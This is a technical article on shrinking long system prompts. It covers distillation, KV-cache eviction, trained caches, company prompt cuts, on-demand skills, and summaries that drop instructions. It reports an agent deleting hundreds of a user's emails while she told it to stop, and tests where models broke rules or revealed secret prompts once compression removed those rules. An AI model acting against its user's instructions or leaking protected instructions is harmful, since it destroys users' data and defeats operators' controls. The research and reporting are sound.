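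Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, built on the same code and got weaker results on the same two tasks. They tuned a system prompt for each of four models and averaged the last three saved versions of each trained model. In seven of eight cases, the trained model without the prompt scored 0.3 to 2.5 points below the original model with it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 71.2% with no prompt to 69.3% after distillation. Distillation seems to preserve most of a useful prompt's effect but is unlikely to improve on a well-tuned prompt.

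Changing the weights can also affect unrelated abilities. Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the safety prompt and found that its medical accuracy held up, at about 4 points higher than with the older method. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the medical prompt, and its safety accuracy fell substantially even with the on-policy method. These results don't contradict each other, because the trials used different models and trained them on different prompts, but the second shows that on-policy training doesn't always preserve other abilities.

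When Wang and colleagues gave trained models the prompt that the training was meant to replace, accuracy dropped in eight of 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks included medical questions, games and math. On the medical questions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama fell from 74.8% to 65.3%, and 15.7% of the answers it had got right without the prompt became wrong. The training loss measures only how the student model behaves without the prompt, so it doesn't constrain the student's behavior when the prompt is present.

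Wang and colleagues added a second loss that keeps the student's probabilities with the prompt close to those without it. This lowered the share of right answers that turned wrong for 12 of the 14 combinations. In the Llama example, the share fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. They ran each experiment with only one random seed.

The remedy may suit research better than a product whose rules change, because it trains the model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt is there. If an airline later put the prompt back with the refund limit changed from 24 hours to 48, the model might keep applying the old limit. The main trials did not test this, since they restored the original prompt rather than an edited one.

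### Dropping entries from the cache

A third approach processes the full prompt once and then deletes part of its KV cache, so that each decoding step reads less memory. This differs from deleting words from the text because the remaining keys and values already carry some information from earlier tokens. If the entry for "not" is deleted, for example, the entry for the next word may still contain some information about it.

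An eviction policy decides which entries to drop. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five:

| Policy | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and the most recent ones |
| H2O | Tokens that have received the most attention in total |
| TOVA | Tokens with the highest current attention |
| K-Norm | Tokens whose keys have the smallest magnitude, since these tend to receive more attention |
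| SnapKV | The last few tokens, and the earlier tokens to which they attend most |

One study tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 prompts with rules that a program can check. As cache compression increased, different kinds of rules failed at different rates. With StreamingLLM, for example, Llama almost always obeyed a rule about which language to use when other rules were present and compression was light, but its compliance fell quickly as compression increased. Average accuracy hides this, because a model can stop following one rule while still following the others.

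To trace the cause, Chen, Geh and colleagues built system prompts from two parts, an instruction to keep the prompt secret and a task rule. They then asked the model to repeat its instructions and measured how much of the task rule appeared in the reply. A larger share meant the model had lost the secrecy rule.

When the secrecy rule came first, the models generally kept following the task rule even under heavy compression, but they soon began revealing their instructions. When the task rule came first, they quickly stopped following it instead. In both orders, the policies tended to keep more of whichever part came last. This bias was strongest for StreamingLLM and SnapKV, as expected, because both explicitly favor the end of the text. If an airline moved its refund rules from the bottom of the prompt to the top, compression could remove them.

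At the highest compression levels, the models revealed less of the prompt again because they had lost too much of it to repeat. A developer who tested only at those levels might wrongly conclude that the secrecy rule had survived compression.

Chen, Geh and colleagues propose fair eviction, which keeps the same share of every part of the prompt. If parts X and Y have n_X and n_Y tokens, and the policy keeps b_X and b_Y of them, the condition is

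$$\frac{b_X}{n_X}=\frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens on privacy and 800 on refunds, and the cache has room for 500. Fair eviction keeps 100 entries from the privacy part and 400 from the refund part, applying the chosen eviction policy within each part. Whitelisting instead protects particular words from eviction, which leaves less room for the rest. In the experiment, the protected words were the core of the secrecy rule.

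They scored each change as the average of the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, at compression ratios of about 1.7× to 3.3×. Fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen, and SnapKV by about 0.05 on both. The other three policies gained at most 0.025, and in four of the six policy and model combinations the reported margin of error included zero. On Qwen, whitelisting did better than fair eviction for every policy except StreamingLLM.

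Keeping an equal share of each part's entries doesn't guarantee that a rule survives. K-Norm kept nearly equal shares of both parts but did badly because it dropped the wrong tokens within each. At 2× compression, a six-token ban on promising refunds would keep only three entries, and those might not be the ones that matter. Someone also has to mark where each rule begins and ends. Whitelisting seems safer for a few critical rules, but whitelisting the whole prompt would give up the compression.

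### Training a compact cache

A developer can also train new cache entries instead of choosing which existing ones to keep. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a small cache of keys and values for one long text and leave the model's weights unchanged. They start from the real cache of the text's opening tokens, which works far better than starting from random numbers.

When the cache was trained only to predict the text, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions poorly. A method called self-study addresses this by giving the model pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens and having it generate a conversation with itself about each one. The cache is then trained on these conversations by context distillation, and the teacher is the model that has the piece in its context.

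On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the trained caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average, and a server could generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips.

In one test, Llama 8B had to translate from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, using a 484,000-token textbook that was too long for its 128,000-token window. With a cache trained on the whole book, the model scored 11 points higher than with the opening of the book in its window. The teacher saw only a short piece at a time, so its own trouble with long inputs mattered less. These trials used documents rather than rules, but a similar design might help with system prompts if the teacher saw only the few rules relevant to each question.

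Newer methods are much faster than *Cartridges*, which optimizes every number in the cache through repeated training steps. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) keeps selected original keys and adjusts their weights and values so that attention gives nearly the same result as before. *The KV-Surgeon* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2026) improves the selection. Removing one entry changes the attention weights of all the others, so it scores each possible deletion after letting the remaining entries compensate.

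At 50× compression, KV-Surgeon averaged 65.1% on question-answering tests and took about 145 seconds per text, compared with 62.0% and 138 seconds for attention matching. At 5× and 10×, the best existing methods already lost almost no accuracy. These lower ratios are more relevant to system prompts, because a 10,000-token prompt compressed 5× would take up 2,000 positions, which is small enough for most purposes.

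Wagner and colleagues also require the compact cache to receive about the same total attention as the original. This matters for a system prompt because the model divides its attention between the prompt's rules and the conversation. Without this requirement, a compact cache could reproduce the prompt's content exactly and still influence the model less than the original would once a long conversation follows.

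Trained caches may make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the stored document. Eyuboglu and colleagues gave a model unrelated general-knowledge questions and found that accuracy barely changed as the cache grew, from 54.7% to 54.3%. When they stored the document in small added weights instead, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. But *Cartridges++*, a 2026 paper from Apple by Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, tested unrelated questions more broadly and found considerable damage from trained caches. Models did worse on general knowledge and on following instructions in the user's message, and they sometimes attributed their answers to the irrelevant document. The trained cache disturbed them more than the full document did. Eviction disturbed other behavior less than the trained cache but lost more of the document.

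Laguna and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to mix general questions into the training, using the model without the document as the teacher. A mix with as little as 1% general questions helped, and they settled on 5%. The second is a router that removes the cache when a question seems unrelated to the document. It chose correctly for more than 90% of related questions and more than 90% of unrelated ones.

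Neither remedy transfers directly to a system prompt, because its rules still apply when the user changes the subject. An airline's prompt may include a rule for passengers who ask the assistant for medical advice, but a router would treat that question as off topic and remove the rule. The mixed-in training would have a similar effect, since it teaches the model to answer general questions as if it had no prompt. A developer could use the model with the full prompt as the teacher for those questions too, but then the training would no longer restore the model's ordinary behavior.

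### Changing and checking a prompt that nobody can read

| | To change a rule | What a person can inspect | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned token | Train the token again | The prompt as the model reconstructs it | Training through the model, and control of its input embeddings |
| Trained weights | Train the model again, preferably from the original weights | Only the model's behavior | The weights themselves, and a server to run the new version |
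| Cache after eviction | Process the new prompt and evict again | Which tokens of each rule remain | Control of the serving software |
| Trained compact cache | Train or fit the cache again | Very little | Control of the cache, and for *Cartridges* training through the model |

A company that only sends text to a commercial model can't use any of these methods unless the provider offers them. With open models, learned tokens or a compact cache allow one copy of the model to serve many prompts. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that existing servers can load a trained cache like any other stored prefix. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections with a separate cache for each part, which suggests that one group of rules could be replaced without retraining the caches for the others. Trained weights are the least flexible because each product needs its own version.

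Only eviction leaves a record that a developer can compare with the original rule by rule. Keeping 90% of the refund section but 10% of the privacy section, for example, is an obvious warning. The keep rate still can't show whether the surviving entries are enough, as K-Norm's results demonstrate. Research on what trained caches contain has barely begun. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) calls itself a preliminary investigation. Its title describes the keys as "shareable routers", meaning that they direct attention in a way that other caches can reuse, but this is far from letting a developer find a particular rule in the cache.

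With any of the three approaches, a developer would probably notice a lost rule only by testing for it, for example with the previous section's rule-by-rule comparison against the original prompt.

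## What companies do with long system prompts in deployed products

Anthropic shortened the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, by rewriting and deleting rules rather than using any of the automatic methods above. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

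### What Anthropic cut

Anthropic's main reason was that the rules constrained the newer models too much. Staff who read transcripts of their own use found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, other instruction files and the user gave conflicting instructions. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took extra reasoning.

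Other rules were right in most cases but not all. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that a rule to verify every change to a user interface makes little sense when someone asks for a quick fix to one line of text (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments | Write none by default, and never more than one short line | Match the surrounding code |
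| Interface changes | Always verify | Run the app after larger changes |
| Code review | Detailed instructions in the prompt | A separate file that the model opens when needed |
| Use of tools | Examples, with some instructions in two places | One description per tool, with clearer parameters |
| Some tool definitions | Always in the context | The model searches for them first |

Some of the text therefore moved elsewhere, and the cut doesn't show that the model can do without all of it.

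The prompt was also fairly short to begin with. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes an independent capture in which the version for Opus shrank from 2,686 words to 830 (a 69% cut), or to 514 (81%) with the memory feature off. In tokens, the prompt went from about 3,600 to 1,100 or 700, not counting tool descriptions. With caching, removing 2,500 tokens saves about a twentieth of a cent per request at Fable 5.2's prices, so cost can hardly have been the main motive. The result is also weak evidence about what would happen to a 50,000-token prompt.

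Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full prompt in the same capture. Wu confirmed that only the most advanced models get the short prompt. A company that runs several models may therefore need several prompts.

### How much the coding tests can show

Anthropic hasn't published the scores behind "no measurable loss" or the smallest loss its tests could detect. The second figure matters because a small test can miss a large change. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) simulated a test with 17 coding tasks, each run three times, and found that it would miss a 30-point change in the success rate 43% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point change would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Anthropic's collection of tests is probably much larger, but Wu told Willison that the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a given edit improves the product. Its tests of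 behavior, as opposed to coding ability, are still incomplete.

Coding tests are also a poor way to check whether a rarely needed safeguard still works, for the same reason that ProCut's test cases could miss one. Anthropic explains that some of the old rules existed to avoid worst cases such as deleted files, but it doesn't report separate results for those rules.

Users who switched to a new model got the new prompt at the same time, so they can't tell which change caused any difference they noticed. Anthropic's statement implies that the company compared both prompts on the same new models, but doesn't describe the comparison.

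In guidance for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. This is again a company's own test on coding tasks. Both reports fit the controlled finding that each added rule makes the others harder to follow, but the companies changed wording, examples and tool descriptions as well as the number of rules.

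### Chat prompts have stayed long

Anthropic has made no comparable cut to the prompt for its consumer chat product. It publishes the main text of that prompt, and Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, counted the words:

| Date | Model | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Opus 3 | 350 |
| November 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | 4,112 |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | 1,706 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 3,678 |
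| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 3,283 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3,227 |

The 2024 peak is inflated because that entry contains two similar sets of instructions, one for text and one for images. The prompt shrank by only 12% between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

Much of the text deals with situations where a mistake could do serious harm. The prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that gives the English original, has long passages on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders. A coding benchmark would not show whether to keep or delete any of these. Anthropic's advice to simplify also makes an exception for "highly important areas", where it accepts tighter constraints.

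The published system prompt is only part of what the model receives. For Fable 5, the published text has about 22,000 characters, while a leaked copy has about 120,000. The leaked copy includes definitions of 22 tools, according to a forum post about it, *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*. The published text takes about 4,400 tokens, and the leaked copy would take about 24,000 at the same ratio of characters to tokens.

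Some evidence supports the leak. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt. The model described further blocks on memory, search and file creation, which depend on the features a user has turned on. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but this account fits the leaked copy.

Willison also notes that the published prompt's only placeholder for the current date comes a few lines from the end, which suits caching.

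### How rules enter and leave

In *Claude's System Prompt*, a study of an earlier version, Breunig (2025) uses the term "hot fixes" for lines that counter a model's known errors, such as miscounting letters. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) gives a newer example, a rule added in the 5.1 prompt against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig suggests that the habit of using these words was hard to train away or that Anthropic noticed it too late.

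Anthropic has confirmed that it also uses the prompt this way for serious problems. In its system card for Fable 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. It largely dealt with both by updating the chat prompt. That prompt applies only to Anthropic's own chat products, so developers who build on the same model don't get those rules and may need to write similar ones.

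Companies can also remove rules once training has made them unnecessary. Breunig traced nine rules from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, including bans on emojis and on certain words, and inferred from the prompts that training had made many such rules redundant. The effect of training doesn't always last, since the problem with the word "honestly" came back. A rule can disappear for other reasons too. Fable 5.1's prompt, for example, no longer forbids Claude to encourage people to keep talking to it, and Breunig can't tell whether the old rule caused abrupt endings or reduced use of the product.

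One revision can shorten some rules and lengthen others, as the two clearest examples from the leaked copy show. Fable 5's prompt specified one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The 5.1 prompt replaced these numbers with a one-sentence instruction to run as many searches as a good answer needs. The revision also expanded the definition of financial details from one line to a long list, which counts savings balances as sensitive but not rent payments or savings goals.

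A capable model can determine how many searches a question needs without instructions, but even a better model would need the prompt to state rules that a company has chosen, such as an airline's 24-hour refund limit or a distinction between two kinds of financial detail.

Old instructions can make a newer model perform worse. Breunig describes a reviewer who got poor slides from Fable with existing instructions and much better ones after deleting a good part of those instructions. Breunig tentatively suggests that the new models follow detailed instructions too literally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to review instructions written for earlier models. It also warns that accumulated caution can lead an agent to ask for approvals it doesn't need.

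### Loading rules only when needed

The alternative to one consolidated prompt is to keep a short index in the prompt and store the full instructions elsewhere. Anthropic calls such a set of instructions a skill. The process has three steps:

1. The system prompt contains the name of each skill and a line about when to use it.
2. The model compares the user's request with these descriptions and decides whether to open a skill.
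3. If it does, the full text enters the conversation after the system prompt, which leaves the cached opening intact.

Tool search works the same way for tool definitions. The savings depend on how many skills a conversation needs. If an airline has 20 skills of 1,000 tokens each, with 50-token descriptions, a conversation that needs two of them uses 3,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

The risk lies in the second step. If the model opens the right skill with probability q, obeys the rule with probability a when it has the text, and would have acted correctly anyway with probability b, then

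$$P(\text{rule obeyed})=qa+(1-q)b$$

Suppose a model obeys a refund rule 86% of the time in a long consolidated prompt, 98% of the time when it sees the rule with only a few others, and 20% of the time when it hasn't seen the rule. Putting the rule in a skill that the model loads on demand then improves obedience only if the model opens the skill at least 85% of the time.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) describes a test in which coding agents had a skill containing documentation for a new version of Next.js, Vercel's web framework. The agents never opened the skill in 56% of cases. The pass rate was 53% without any documentation and no higher with the skill. The best pass rate with skills was 79%, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, but only when the agents were explicitly told to use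 them. The agents passed every test when a compressed index of the documentation was always in the context.

The agents opened the skill in 44% of cases and the pass rate still didn't rise, so failure to open it can't be the whole explanation. They may have opened it mostly for tasks they could already do. The best-performing setup also relied partly on loading, since its permanent text was an index to the documentation. The test covers one framework and models from early 2026. Anthropic now describes Claude Code as very competent at loading the right material but gives no success rate.

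A request for a code review makes it obvious that the code-review skill is relevant, but often nothing in a request signals that a rule on passport numbers applies. Skills therefore seem best suited to procedures for recognizable tasks, while prohibitions that apply everywhere are safer in the permanent prompt.

### Studies of instruction files

Many software projects now include a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software loads this file into context at the start of every session, so it works much like a system prompt. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, which averaged 641 words. It also tested files generated by the agents, both on these tasks and on 300 tasks from better-known projects.

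The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 0.5% to 2%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost by 20% to 23%. The agents followed the instructions well, which led them to test and explore more. A file of 641 words is only about 850 tokens, so most of the added cost probably came from this extra work.

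Khatri compared three arrangements on real programming tasks, 15 for Claude Code and 17 for OpenAI's Codex:

| Share of runs that passed | No file | Whole file in the context | Files read on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is distinguishable from chance, and the study is too small to rule out effects of several points. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents failed because of programming mistakes and poor design choices, not for lack of information in the file. Vercel's agents did lack information, because the documentation was newer than their training. That may be why a permanent file helped them much more than it helped the agents in this study.

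On all 11 tasks compared, Claude Code did write fewer tokens to the cache with on-demand files than with no file. Khatri attributes this to the short hint that replaces the full file, but that can't explain an advantage over no file, where the prompt is even shorter.

One project's file included a useful warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and this had a clearer effect on how the agent worked. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per task without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its context and 1.67 times when it could read the file on demand. Average working time fell from 2,689 seconds to just over 2,030 in the on-demand case. These results come from at most five tasks, and Khatri found the effect only after the main analysis.

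Both studies score the finished code, so an agent would still count as a success if it passed every test but broke a rule in the file, for example by changing something it should have left alone.

### Instructions lost when a history is summarized

Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, can drop instructions a user gave during the conversation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to the account Willison quotes, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

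The agent kept deleting emails while Yue repeatedly messaged it to stop. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds of emails and she had to intervene physically. Yue herself attributes the agent's behavior to compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but acknowledged she might have missed one.

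Controlled tests show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. With the rule still in the context, no model broke it. After the software summarized the history, the models broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. When the summary kept the rule, no model broke it.

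Violations of ordinary company policies rose the most, by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for requests such as deleting a production database, which models often refuse even without a rule. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so these violation rates are probably higher than in most products.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used longer, more realistic programming tasks. The user's first message contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, and 1.93 were missing by the tenth, even though the software had asked the model to preserve lasting constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

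Task scores hardly reflected this. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly, earlier and more frequent summaries made no measurable difference to performance. The agents could recover their progress from files on disk but not the rules, which existed only in the conversation. The study doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the observed cheating began before the first summary.

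Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Compaction is much less likely to drop a rule in the system prompt, because the software normally resends that prompt in full alongside the summary. When Chen moved the same policies from the user's message to the system message, compaction no longer increased violations. The text of a skill enters the conversation like any other message, so a summary could presumably drop it, and the model would then have to detect that it needs the skill again. When rules were outside the system prompt, Chen added them back word for word after each summary, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.
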